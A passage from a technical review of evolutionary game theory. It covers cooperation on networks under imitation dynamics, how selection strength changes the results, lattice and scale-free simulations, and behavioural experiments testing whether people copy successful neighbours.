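- The cooperator pays c once and every neighbour receives b in full, as when someone tidies a shared park or publishes free software.

On regular graphs, weak pairwise comparison favours none of them. On a star of 100 players, it favours cooperation when b/c exceeds the following values:

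| Cost and benefit | Payoffs added | Payoffs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per neighbour, benefit per neighbour | 3.21 | never |
| Fixed cost, divided benefit | 0.062 | 3.21 |
| Fixed cost, benefit per neighbour | 0.064 | never |

The difference comes from the hub, because leaves copy its strategy. A cooperating hub collects benefits from more and more cooperating leaves, so it earns much more than any leaf and is hard to displace. A defecting hub soon loses its advantage because its leaves defect too and stop providing benefits. Averaging payoffs removes most of the hub's lead because it divides the hub's income by the number of leaves.

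The star has to be large enough for this to work. In the donation game with added payoffs and n leaves, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = (n + 1)(3n − 1)/(n² − 6n + 1).

On a star, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is negative for up to five leaves, so cooperation fails on a row of three nodes, which is a star with two leaves. The ratio is 119 for six leaves and 7.8 for ten, and it approaches 3 as the star grows.

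The advantage of death-birth updating over pairwise comparison on regular graphs also does not hold on every network. On a star, death-birth updating never favours cooperation for any of the three kinds of help. McAvoy and colleagues study "rich clubs", in which a few central players are linked to everyone and the rest only to the centre. With six central players and a very large periphery, pairwise comparison favours cooperation in the donation game when b/c exceeds 23, while death-birth updating never does. On several large stars joined at their hubs, however, the death-birth threshold approaches 1, while the pairwise-comparison threshold stays above 2.

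Whether some ratio b/c is large enough for cooperation to succeed depends only on how the benefits are distributed, while the costs affect how large that ratio must be. Cooperation can therefore succeed on the same networks in the donation game as when help has a fixed cost and gives every neighbour the full benefit. In a karate club of 34 members that split in two, cooperation with a benefit divided among neighbours can succeed under pairwise comparison in the whole club and in both halves. With the other two kinds of help, it can succeed in the whole club but in only one of the halves.

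In the donation game, b must still exceed c on every network for selection to favour cooperators. If b is at most c, no cooperator can earn more than zero and no defector can earn less, so copying never favours cooperators. With a fixed cost per cooperator, selection can favour cooperation even when it reduces the population's total payoff. An example is a star of 500 players where each cooperator pays c = 1 and provides a benefit of b = 0.1, divided among its neighbours. If cooperators take over, the hub earns 48.9, each of the other 499 players loses almost 1, and the population is 450 worse off than if everyone had defected.

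This also happens on networks other than stars. McAvoy and colleagues generated a million networks of 100 players by adding players one at a time, each tending to link to someone already well connected. With a divided benefit, the critical ratio was often below 1, and at that ratio most players were worse off under full cooperation than under full defection.

Sharing part of the benefit more widely can help the poorest players. On a star of 100 with b = 2 and c = 1, each leaf would lose almost 1 under full cooperation. If every cooperator puts about half of its benefit into a pool that everyone shares equally, the leaves break even. The critical ratio doubles from 0.062 to about 0.12, still far below the actual ratio of 2.

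McAvoy and colleagues also show that dividing b among all neighbours has the same first-order effect as giving all of it to one neighbour chosen at random. This is because the first-order term is linear in payoffs, so only expected payoffs matter.

### A constant reluctance to copy

The meeting-time argument explains why inertia left the pairwise-comparison threshold unchanged on Wang and Szolnoki's lattices, and extends the result to any network. If copying has probability g(βΔ), inertia lowers g(0) from one half, so all histories move more slowly and linked players disagree for longer. The push on each link is proportional to g′(0), which inertia also changes. Together, these effects multiply the whole first-order term by r = 2g′(0)/g(0), the same constant as in a well-mixed population, so inertia changes the strength of selection but not its direction.

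The argument assumes that all players are equally likely to copy an equally successful neighbour. If player i has k_i neighbours and copies an equally successful one with probability g_i, the weight that keeps neutral drift balanced is proportional to k_i/g_i. A player half as likely to copy as others with the same number of neighbours has twice their weight, because it keeps its strategy longer and its neighbours have more chances to copy it. Players who rarely copy can thus act somewhat like hubs, and the threshold may move.

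### Games that change with behaviour

The same equations apply when cooperation changes the game. For pairs that play for b₁ after mutual cooperation and for a smaller b₂ otherwise, the condition (b₁ − b₂)/c > 2 from the previous section holds on large regular graphs. *Effects of Stochastic Games* replaces the changing games with a single table of average payoffs and derives the condition for any network. Using τ₂ = τ₁ − 1, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

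b₁ − b₂ > 2(cτ₁ + b₂)/(τ₁ − 1).

On a regular graph of 100 players with c = 1, the required difference is 2.06 when b₂ = 2 but 4.06 when b₂ = 100. The smaller benefit, b₂, matters unless it is negligible compared with cN. On a star of 100 with averaged payoffs and b₂ = 2, the required difference is 5.1. Changing games can thus rescue cooperation on irregular networks too, but this is harder when histories meet quickly. Simulations on a network with hubs, with ten million runs per setting and β = 0.01, closely matched the predicted thresholds.

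In the snowdrift game, switching between games works against cooperation because a player who shovels alone also receives only b₂. In a large well-mixed population, a lone cooperator does better than neutral if the average of b₁ and b₂ exceeds 1.25c. If pairs always played for b₁, only b₁ would have to exceed 1.25c.

### Networks that rewire quickly

All these results assume that the network stays fixed while strategies change. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, instead study networks whose links adjust almost at once. Each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of a link is the average of its two players' levels. Players move towards their neighbours' levels at a rate given by the full Fermi function, and payoffs add up over links.

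More cooperative players now have stronger links and collect more benefits, so b no longer cancels. If the average level in the population is m, a player at level y earns more than a less cooperative one at level x when

(b − c)m > c(x + y).

For two players close to the average, this means b > 3c. In numerical solutions, the advantage over a complete network with fixed links also changes from negligible to large at b/c = 3.

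Even random copying (β = 0) favours cooperation in this model. Players are more likely to copy neighbours with stronger links, who tend to be more cooperative, so the average level of cooperation rises from any mixed starting point. On a fixed network, weighting players by their number of neighbours makes the one-half terms cancel whatever the strategies are. Here the links depend on the strategies, so the one-half terms favour cooperation and can outweigh a weak effect of payoffs.

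## What happens when selection is not weak?

In pair approximation, pairwise comparison under weak selection eliminates cooperators from every prisoner's dilemma on a regular network. In simulations with a larger β, cooperators and defectors often coexist indefinitely. The strongest temptation to defect that cooperators can survive depends on β and on whether the network contains triangles. Most of these simulations come from physicists, who report the noise K = 1/β, so a small K means strong selection.

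### Clusters on a square lattice

Szabó and Tőke reduced the game to a single parameter, T, the temptation to defect. A defector earns T against a cooperator, two cooperators earn 1 each, and all other payoffs are zero. When T is above 1, this is a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating against a cooperator and the same payoff against a defector. In their main model, each player adds up its payoffs from playing its four neighbours and itself. They simulated lattices with 200 to 1,000 players on each side, started from random arrangements, and measured the share of cooperators once it had settled.

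Selection in these simulations is far from weak. At T = 1.6, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 6.4, and a cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns 1 from playing itself. With K = 0.5 (β = 2), βΔ can therefore reach 10.8, while the one-half approximation gives valid probabilities only up to βΔ = 2.

At K = 0.5, cooperators took over the whole lattice when T was below 1.2687, and defectors took over when T was above 1.6644. Between these values, the two coexisted, and the share of cooperators fell continuously as T rose. At K = 0.1, cooperators survived up to T = 1.8472. When Szabó and Tőke added the four diagonal neighbours, the highest T at which cooperators survived dropped below 1.4 at every noise level they tried.

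Near the upper limit, the surviving cooperators live in scattered colonies that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish. Near the lower limit, small groups of defectors move at random through a population of cooperators. A lone defector earns 4T, while its four neighbours earn 4 each, so one of them soon copies it. The two defectors then earn only 3T each. If T is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 that the surrounding cooperators earn, so one of the defectors soon becomes a cooperator. The group moves as these steps repeat.

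Close to the upper limit, the share of cooperators shrinks in proportion to the distance from the limit raised to a power of about 0.58. This exponent is the same as in two-dimensional directed percolation, a standard model of anything that spreads between neighbours and cannot restart once it has died out, such as an infection without outside sources.

### What playing oneself adds

Self-play adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's. A player with j cooperating neighbours earns j + 1 by cooperating and Tj by defecting. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to any neighbourhood when T is below 1.25. Above 1.25, it is the best reply only when few neighbours cooperate, which makes the game a snowdrift game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

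Cooperators could survive this game even without a lattice. Suppose each player met four random partners and itself. Cooperators would earn 4x + 1 on average and defectors 4Tx, so for T above 1.25 the population would settle at a share of 1/(4(T − 1)) cooperators. At T = 1.4 this is 62.5%, but Szabó and Tőke's lattice had 51.5% at K = 0.1. At T = 1.7 it is 36%, but the lattice had no cooperators at K = 0.5. In both cases the lattice reduced cooperation below the level that self-play alone would sustain.

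Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, found that cooperators on the same lattice without self-play survive up to T = 1.078 at the most favourable noise level. The square lattice can therefore sustain cooperation in a real prisoner's dilemma under the Fermi rule, but only when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is at most about 8% higher than the payoff for cooperating with one.

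### Noise and triangles

Simulations without self-play are the better test of the weak-selection prediction. For this game on a regular graph, both parts of the network equation are multiples of 1 − T, so cooperators should die out whenever T is above 1. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki measured the survival limit, the T at which cooperators disappear, for many values of K. On the square lattice, the limit is highest at about K = 0.32, or β ≈ 3. It falls to 1 as K grows, in line with the weak-selection result, and also as K approaches zero.

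The kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, also gives each player four neighbours. Its survival limit is 3/2 at zero noise and declines steadily as K rises, so a little noise never helps. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that the difference depends on whether overlapping triangles connect across the whole network. In their third lattice, players form groups of four who are all linked to each other, and each player has one link outside the group. This lattice has more triangles than the kagome lattice, but none of them span two groups, and its survival limits were almost the same as the square lattice's.

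Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, repeated the comparison on two kinds of random network, with 40,000 to 4 million players and four neighbours each. One was an ordinary random regular graph, which has almost no short loops, and the other consisted of triangles joined at random.

| Network, four neighbours per player | Do triangles connect across the network? | Survival limit for T as K approaches 0 | Effect of raising K from 0 |
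|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | no triangles | 1 | rises to 1.078 near K = 0.32, then falls to 1 |
| Random regular graph | almost no triangles | 1 | rises until about K = 0.37, then falls to 1 |
| Linked groups of four | no | 1 | much like the square lattice |
| Kagome lattice | yes | 3/2 | falls steadily |
| Random network of triangles | yes | about 3/2 | falls steadily |

Vukov and colleagues explain the threshold of 3/2 with a short calculation. Suppose three cooperators form a triangle among defectors, so each earns 2. One of them, P, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, who each earn T from P. At low noise, one of these defectors soon copies P. P now earns 3, and the remaining defector earns 2T because it has two cooperating neighbours. If T is below 3/2, P still earns more, so the remaining defector is likely to copy P too, which completes a second triangle of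 cooperators. It has to do so before the new cooperator, which earns only 1 in the meantime, switches back to defection.

Without triangles, cooperators cannot form stable groups of three, and they rely on players occasionally copying a neighbour who earns less to spread. But too much noise makes payoffs irrelevant. Longer loops also hold cooperators back, because a defector between two growing branches of cooperators can exploit both. For this reason the random network of triangles supports more cooperation than the kagome lattice, and when the noise level K is above about 0.4, the ordinary random regular graph supports more than any of the others.

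Szolnoki and colleagues let the noise level K spread by imitation. Each player had its own K, and a player comparing itself with a neighbour could copy the neighbour's strategy, its K, or both. On a square lattice of a million players with T = 1.05, a single K took over after about 1,000 rounds. This value was close to the K that makes cooperation most common when all players share it. If cooperators died out first, all payoffs became equal and the remaining values of K drifted at random.

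Intermediate selection can also help cooperators under birth-death updating, which is equivalent to pairwise comparison on regular graphs only when selection is weak. In *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021) found cases in which costly help evolves at intermediate selection intensities, where there is enough noise for a rare helper to gain a foothold and enough selection for helping to spread. They also showed that giving a whole benefit to one random neighbour can lead to completely different dynamics from dividing it among all neighbours, although the two are equivalent under weak selection.

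### Which steps of the weak-selection argument fail

The derivation of the network equation replaces the Fermi function with a line, assumes that strategies are arranged as they would be under random copying, and assumes that this arrangement settles before the share of cooperators changes. Each of these steps fails as β grows.

The linear approximation fails because copying probabilities cannot exceed 1. The exact net gain of cooperators per mixed link is the mean of tanh(βΔ/2), where Δ is the cooperator's payoff lead, so the average lead no longer determines the result. One example is a regular graph with four neighbours per node, T = 1.05 and β = 3, with strategies arranged as random copying would leave them. When half the population cooperates, the linear approximation gives a net gain of −0.150 and the exact rule gives −0.034, so most of the defectors' advantage disappears. When cooperators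 are rare, however, the approximation gives −0.075 and the exact rule gives −0.070. The curvature of the Fermi rule alone therefore cannot explain why cooperators survive on the square lattice at these values.

The arrangement of strategies must also change. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little and soon switches, whereas one inside a cluster earns more and others copy it. If a cooperator is linked to a defector, each of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperates with probability 1/3 under random copying when cooperators are rare. Raising this probability to about 0.36 would cancel the −0.070 if the defector's other neighbours all still defect. Modest extra clustering can therefore reverse the outcome. Weak-selection theory leaves out this extra clustering because its effect on the share of cooperators is of order β².

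The separation of time scales also fails. With four neighbours per player, pairs need about 3.9 units of time to settle, but under the weak-selection equation for the donation game with c = 1, cooperators would fall from 50% to 27% in 0.75 units at β = 1. An equation that tracks only the share of cooperators is then not enough.

Modellers can avoid all three problems by putting the full Fermi function into the pair equations and solving them numerically. The equations still rely on pair closure, which works poorly when selection is strong. On the square lattice without self-play, pair closure gives a survival limit of 2 as K approaches zero, while the limit in simulations falls to 1. Approximations using 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 blocks of players give a curve with the right shape.

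Loops in the lattice are only part of the cause of this error. On the random regular graph, where pair closure should work best, Vukov and colleagues still obtained the wrong limit at zero noise with clusters of 5 and 8 players. Only clusters of 11 reproduced the disappearance of cooperators. At low noise, the fate of a cooperator depends on players several links away.

Szabó and Tőke found a similar pattern in their model with self-play. At K = 0.1, pair approximation described the arrangement well at T = 1.4, but it clearly missed the simulated share of cooperators over much of the coexistence range. Approximations based on blocks of four to six players were much more accurate. All of them failed close to the limits of the coexistence range, where the simulated share followed a power law. Blocks of four and six instead gave a linear decline to zero, and blocks of five gave a sudden drop.

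The choice of fitness function also matters under strong selection, because exponential and linear fitness agree only to first order in β. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert prove that exponential fitness, which yields the Fermi rule, is the only continuous choice that meets three conditions: fitness never falls as payoff rises, β acts only as a multiplier on payoffs, and adding the same amount to every competitor's payoff leaves their chances of reproducing unchanged.

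### Networks with hubs

In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) simulated the Fermi rule at β = 10 on networks of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. In each game, a cooperator puts 1 into a shared pot, which is multiplied by F and split equally between the two players. This is a donation game with benefit F/2 and cost 1 − F/2, so F = 1.8 corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 9. A player's payoff is the sum over games with all its neighbours, and half the players cooperate at the start.

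On regular networks, defectors dominated for every F between 1 and 2. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most players have few, cooperators could dominate. Networks with a milder spread of links gave intermediate results. The explanation is the same as for stars under weak selection. Neighbours who copy a cooperating hub increase its income, while neighbours who copy a defecting hub reduce it.

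Pacheco and colleagues also measured how often the number of cooperators rose and fell at each share of cooperators, and averaged the results over many random arrangements. On scale-free networks, the average change was negative when cooperators were rare and positive above a certain share. The whole population therefore behaves as if it were playing a coordination game, although every pair plays a prisoner's dilemma.

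When each cooperator instead divided a fixed contribution of 1 among all its games, cooperation spread much more easily. At F = 1.25, the threshold share of cooperators fell below 0.6%, or 3 players in a network of 500. At F = 1.8, cooperation also survived in networks with about four times as many neighbours per player as in the ordinary version, where cooperators barely survived beyond an average of 10 neighbours.

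These results fit *How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations* (2012), which concludes that the outcome is very sensitive to β on networks where everyone has a similar number of neighbours, and much less sensitive on strongly unequal ones. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, similarly find that unequal networks produce coordination. They also find that cooperators and defectors can coexist on more uniform networks, whereas the regular networks in the 2009 simulations ended in defection. A possible reason for this difference, based on the phase diagrams, is that the strongest selection is not the most favourable to cooperators on networks without connected triangles.

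### Weak and strong selection compared across games

In *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez ran the Fermi rule at β = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on networks of 10,000 players. They fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0, and varied T and the payoff S that a cooperator earns against a defector. The resulting games include prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, but cooperating with a defector gives a negative one.

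On a square lattice with eight neighbours and strong selection, the network helped cooperation in stag hunts and, to a lesser extent, hindered it in snowdrift games. As β fell, the network's effect became smaller and more equal in size across the two games. On scale-free networks, strong selection mainly helped cooperators in snowdrift games, and this effect also faded as β fell. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez conclude that the weak and strong selection limits are not comparable.

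The local term in the weak-selection formula, (1 + S − T)/(k − 2), depends only on the difference between S and T. It is therefore zero for both a stag hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.5 and a snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, even though strong selection generally affects the two kinds of game differently.

In one case, the weak-selection equation even gets the direction of the network's effect wrong. In a stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, cooperators in a well-mixed population spread only if their share exceeds 65%. With eight neighbours, the equation raises this tipping point to 70%. In a simulation on the eight-neighbour lattice that started with 50% cooperators, however, cooperators took over completely. The players used proportional imitation, which gives results similar to the Fermi rule at β = 10. Triangles in the lattice cannot explain the discrepancy, because under weak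 selection extra loops would raise the tipping point further.

The random starting arrangement decided the outcome. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappeared within the first rounds, and patches where cooperators happened to be dense survived and grew. Under weak selection, random copying rearranges the whole lattice many times before payoffs have much effect, so these early patches give no lasting advantage.

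The scale-free results also show that hubs have a limited effect. A cooperating hub gains from every neighbour, whatever the neighbour's strategy, only if S is positive, as in the snowdrift game. In most prisoner's dilemmas, a cooperating hub surrounded by defectors loses on every link, and hubs made little difference in Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez's simulations of these games. On this scale, the donation game of Pacheco and colleagues at F = 1.8 has S = −0.125 and T = 1.125, which is close to the snowdrift games.

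### Sudden transitions in group dilemmas

Some models of group dilemmas have an explosive transition, in which a slight change in the payoffs or the group structure makes cooperation jump from nothing to a high level. In Villegas and Meloni's model, a fraction δ of the games have three players and the rest have two, with T = 1.1. In a large well-mixed population with S = −0.1, cooperators cannot survive when δ is below 1/3. At δ = 1/3 a state in which half the population cooperates becomes possible, and at δ = 0.4 about 70% cooperate in that state. The population reaches this state only if it starts with enough cooperators.

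In a large well-mixed population with two strategies, β changes only the speed of the dynamics, so weak selection does predict the outcome at larger β. Villegas and Meloni also reproduced the jump, and the number of cooperators needed to trigger it, with a model in which every event involves at most two entities and players briefly remember past encounters. The jump therefore does not require group games.

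With two-player games only, cooperators in a large well-mixed population can survive whenever S is positive. Villegas and Meloni simulated a triangular lattice of up to 4,096 players to a side, where each player has six neighbours, and found that cooperators survived only when S exceeded 0.03754. The weak-selection network equation correctly predicts that the threshold rises, but its value of (T − 1)/(k − 1) = 0.02 is only about half the simulated one. When every game was a three-player game, with payoffs chosen to avoid a jump, the threshold was 0.26239.

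Although the thresholds differ by a factor of seven, cooperators died out in the same way in both games. The survival, average size and spread of clusters grown from a single cooperator all followed the power laws of directed percolation, as in Szabó and Tőke's much smaller simulations. These laws describe behaviour very close to extinction, but they do not give the threshold at which extinction happens.

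### When the ranking of strategies changes

Researchers who use weak selection often hope that its ranking of strategies still holds under stronger selection, even if the numbers change. Wu and colleagues tested this in well-mixed populations with mutations so rare that each new strategy dies out or takes over before the next appears. They ranked strategies by long-run frequency, then increased the selection strength β.

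In two-player games with two strategies, the ranking of the strategies never changes as selection gets stronger. Wu and colleagues drew payoffs at random for games with three strategies and found that the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of them, and several times in some. With eight or more strategies, a change was almost certain.

In a public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, punishers contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common strategy under weak selection, but defectors are the most common at moderate selection. A researcher who looked only at small β would conclude that selection favours punishment.

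Under weak selection, a strategy's rank depends on the sum of its advantages and disadvantages against all the others, so a large win against one rival can make up for small losses to several. Under strong selection, the population moves almost only towards the winner of each pairwise contest, and the size of a win matters less.

Checking the limits of weak and strong selection is not enough either. Wu and colleagues prove that for any smooth, strictly increasing copying function, any β and a large enough population, there is a three-strategy game in which all strategies are equally common in both limits, but at least two of them change their order of abundance at that β.

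Recent work still combines weak-selection calculations with strong-selection simulations. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* studies a donation game in which players can first announce that they intend to cooperate. Each of the eight strategies specifies whether to announce and what to do if the partner announces or stays silent. Song and colleagues calculate which strategy is most common in the limit β → 0, but simulate the lattice at β = 10. They state that the calculation offers qualitative guidance and that they compare only trends.

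Song and colleagues found the same two helpful strategies with the weak-selection formula and with simulations. Conditional announcers announce and cooperate only with partners who also announce. Suspicious cooperators stay silent and cooperate only with partners who are also silent. To first order in β, the formula does not distinguish these strategies, but in the simulations they have different roles in a cycle. Unconditional defectors invade suspicious cooperators, conditional announcers invade the defectors, unconditional cooperators replace the conditional announcers, and suspicious cooperators then invade the unconditional cooperators. This cycle keeps defectors from taking over, and Song and colleagues could identify it only by simulating strong selection.

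## Do people copy in this way?

Weak and strong selection can favour different strategies, so predictions about people depend on whether they copy at all and how strongly payoffs influence their copying. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Arne Traulsen, Manfred Milinski and three colleagues tried to measure both with 400 first-year biology students in Germany.

The students played in groups of 16 on a virtual 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined. In each of 25 rounds, every player chose either to cooperate with all four neighbours or to defect against all four. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection 10 cents. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who earned nothing. This is the donation game with a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10, plus 10 cents per player per game, so it is the running lattice example (b = 3, c = 1) played for money.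 After each round, players saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned.

In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other 10, the computer moved everyone to a new random position each round. Cooperation started at about 70% in both conditions and then declined, with no significant difference between them. Stable clusters of cooperators never formed. The lack of a network effect does not help to choose between copying rules, because under death-birth updating with 16 players and four neighbours, weak selection favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds 7, and here it was 3.

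### The measured curve

The experimenters could not see which neighbour, if any, a player compared itself with. They therefore calculated Δ using the best-earning neighbour who had chosen the other action, and measured how often the focal player switched. The focal player had at least one such neighbour in 4,315 of the 5,760 decisions from the fixed groups. For these decisions, the Fermi function fitted best at β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. At this β, a player whose neighbour earned 20 cents more would switch 56% of the time.

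Cooperators and defectors seemed to follow different curves, so the paper also fits the Fermi function with an inertia constant α to each group separately. For cooperators, β was 0.67 ± 0.28 and α was −0.11 ± 0.23, which gives a 53% probability of switching at equal payoffs. For defectors, β was 0.99 ± 0.23 and α was 0.79 ± 0.14, which gives a probability of 31%.

Players also switched when none of their neighbors had played the other strategy. Defectors surrounded by four defectors cooperated in the next round in 25% of 1,400 cases. Cooperators surrounded by four cooperators defected in 28% of cases, though there were only 45 of these. Under the Fermi rule without mutation, both figures would be zero. The paper's summary formulas add this spontaneous switching to the fitted curves, but the data used to fit the curves already include some of it, so the formulas probably overstate how often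 players switch.

A simpler rule, in which players always do what the best earner among themselves and their neighbours did, left 38% of decisions unexplained in the first round. That share, which the paper models as random choice, fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% in the last. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) gives "up to 38%" as the share of strategy changes that imitation leaves unexplained. That figure is the first-round value, and it refers to copying the best neighbour, a much stricter rule than the Fermi rule.

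### Why defecting looks like copying

When there are only two actions, a player who switches almost always adopts something a neighbour is doing. Because defectors usually earn more, a player who defects for any reason appears to be copying a more successful neighbour.

This can produce an upward-sloping curve even if nobody copies. Across all 5,760 decisions, players had just cooperated in 27% of cases. If they had ignored payoffs and defected at random 73% of the time, cooperators would have switched 73% of the time and defectors 27%. On this lattice a defector can earn up to €1.60 more than a cooperating neighbour, while a cooperator can earn at most €0.20 more than a defecting neighbour. Cooperators therefore mostly face positive payoff differences and defectors mostly negative ones, so the switching rate rises with Δ. A rough calculation with randomly scattered cooperators gives a fitted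 β of about 1.3 per euro, close to the measured 1.20.

The separate fits avoid this problem because a general preference for defecting affects the constants, not the slopes. Both slopes are still positive, which is better evidence than the headline β that payoffs matter.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data, now including the groups with changing neighbours, and compared three rules. The first was copying the best-earning neighbour. About 75% of decisions matched it, but almost the same share of players defected. To see how much of the match was due to chance, they kept every player's sequence of actions and shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times. Decisions matched the rule only slightly more often with the real neighbourhoods than with the shuffled ones, although the difference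 was statistically significant (p = 0.001 with fixed neighbours and 0.028 with changing ones).

For the Fermi rule they added random switching that fades over time:

chance of switching in round t = μ_t + (1 − 2μ_t)/(1 + exp(−βΔ + α)), where μ_t = μΓ^(t−1).

| | β | α | μ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.954 |
| Changing neighbours | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 0.49 ± 0.07 | 0.947 |

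These values of β agree with the 2010 estimate if payoffs are in units of 10 cents, as on the players' screens, which would make them 1.5 and 1.7 per euro. The differences between the two treatments were not significant, so players seem to have revised their choices in the same way whether or not they had a fixed neighbourhood. Payoffs have little influence in the first round because, with μ = 0.45, the Fermi term has a weight of only 0.1. Its weight rises to about 0.7 by round 25. This fit also uses one curve for cooperators and defectors, so a preference for defecting can inflate its β.

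### Moody conditional cooperation

The third rule does not use payoffs. A player decides based on how many neighbours cooperated and what it did itself in the previous round. In the 2012 fit, a player who has just cooperated does so again 20% of the time if no neighbour cooperated and 55% if all four did. For a player who has just defected, the chance of cooperating falls from 22% to 14% over the same range.

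Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had discovered this pattern, which they called moody conditional cooperation, in a larger experiment with 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with everyone moving each round, and 58 more with fixed neighbours. Cooperation started above 50%, then settled at around 20% in all three parts.

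More than 70% of choices in the fixed parts matched copying the best-earning neighbour, but the share was no higher than in a thousand random reshufflings of the players. In the final questionnaire, nobody reported copying their best neighbour. When this rule was simulated on the same lattice, cooperation either vanished or took over almost completely, and never settled near the observed level.

The volunteers also differed from each other. In the first part, 125 of the 169 were conditional cooperators, 41 defected always or most of the time, and 3 cooperated always or most of the time. By the last part, the number of defectors had risen to 69. A simulation in which everyone followed the same average rule produced about as much cooperation as the experiment, but far less variation in earnings. Copying models usually give every player the same rule, although players who rarely copy can change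 the outcome.

Conditional cooperation is hard to separate from payoff comparison because a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many neighbours cooperate. In the student experiment, each extra cooperating neighbour raised a player's payoff by 30 cents and so lowered Δ by 30 cents, if the neighbours' payoffs stayed the same. The fitted Fermi rule therefore implies that both cooperators and defectors keep their current action when surrounded by cooperators, as moody conditional cooperation also predicts.

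### Showing and hiding payoffs

Hiding the neighbours' payoffs is one way to separate the two explanations, since people can't compare payoffs they don't see. For *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) recruited 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, to play 50 rounds in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while those in the other four saw only the choices. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, plus one point per game, and each point was worth 2 cents.

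Cooperation fell from 50% to around 30% in both treatments. Grujić and Lenaerts had expected 45–60%, because b/c was larger than the number of neighbours, a condition that earlier experiments had linked to stable cooperation. But with only 16 players, the death-birth threshold for b/c is 7, so there was little theoretical reason to expect the network to help.

They then modelled the log-odds of switching action as a linear function of Δ in points. The constant was −0.879, so players switched about 29% of the time at equal payoffs. The slope was 0.026 when payoffs were hidden and 0.064 when they were visible. When Δ was 10 points, players switched about 35% of the time with hidden payoffs and 44% with visible ones.

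The slope for hidden payoffs can't come from comparing earnings directly, but it would be expected from a preference for defecting or from conditional cooperation. The additional 0.038 is better evidence that people respond to the success of others. That estimate may be less precise than it appears, because the statistical model treats every decision as independent, although they all came from 144 people in nine groups. Grujić and Lenaerts also note that players may have reacted emotionally to earning less than their neighbours, without meaning to copy them. An earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no difference between showing each neighbour's payoff and showing averages, but both treatments gave players some payoff information.

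*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proposes the same kind of experiment to distinguish imitation from self-evaluation, in which players judge their payoff without comparing it with anyone else's. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models learning as introspection, in which players consider alternatives to their own strategy. The paper argues that copying is less plausible when players have different partners, because a strategy that works for one may not work for another. Players on a network usually have different partners.

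### Fitting the model to outcomes

Some recent studies fit a Fermi model to behaviour across a whole population. A good fit does not by itself show that individuals follow the Fermi rule, because different individual rules can produce the same totals.

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, observed 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages playing ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed, anonymous groups of five. They calibrated a Fermi imitation model to the data, with an imitation intensity of about 0.5. Groups tended to settle early on either high or low contributions, and a group was very likely to finish high if about 60% of its members contributed more than average at the start. When the others' contributions rose in one round, a player's contribution rose by about the same amount in the next.

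Copying whoever earns more would not produce this response, because the members who contribute least earn the most. Papamichalis and colleagues interpret the effect as people updating their idea of the norm.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people in a simplified race to develop a technology. In each round, both chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid but unsafe option. The winner risked losing everything, and this risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the main analysis, the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, although this effect was weaker in a model that allowed for differences between pairs.

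They compared these choices with a Fermi model of a well-mixed population, in which players copied whole strategies such as "start safe, then repeat the opponent's last action". With the mutation rate fixed at 5%, the model fitted best at β = 0.01, whereas the reference value was 2. Total payoffs in the model reach about 110, so βΔ is at most about 1 at the best fit, while β = 2 makes copying almost deterministic.

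This is only indirect evidence for weak selection. The fit uses three numbers, the median frequency of unsafe choices at each risk level, and each participant ran one race against one opponent, so there was no wider population to copy from. β may be low simply because people's choices varied more than strategy payoffs can explain.

### What the estimates mean for one half plus a linear term

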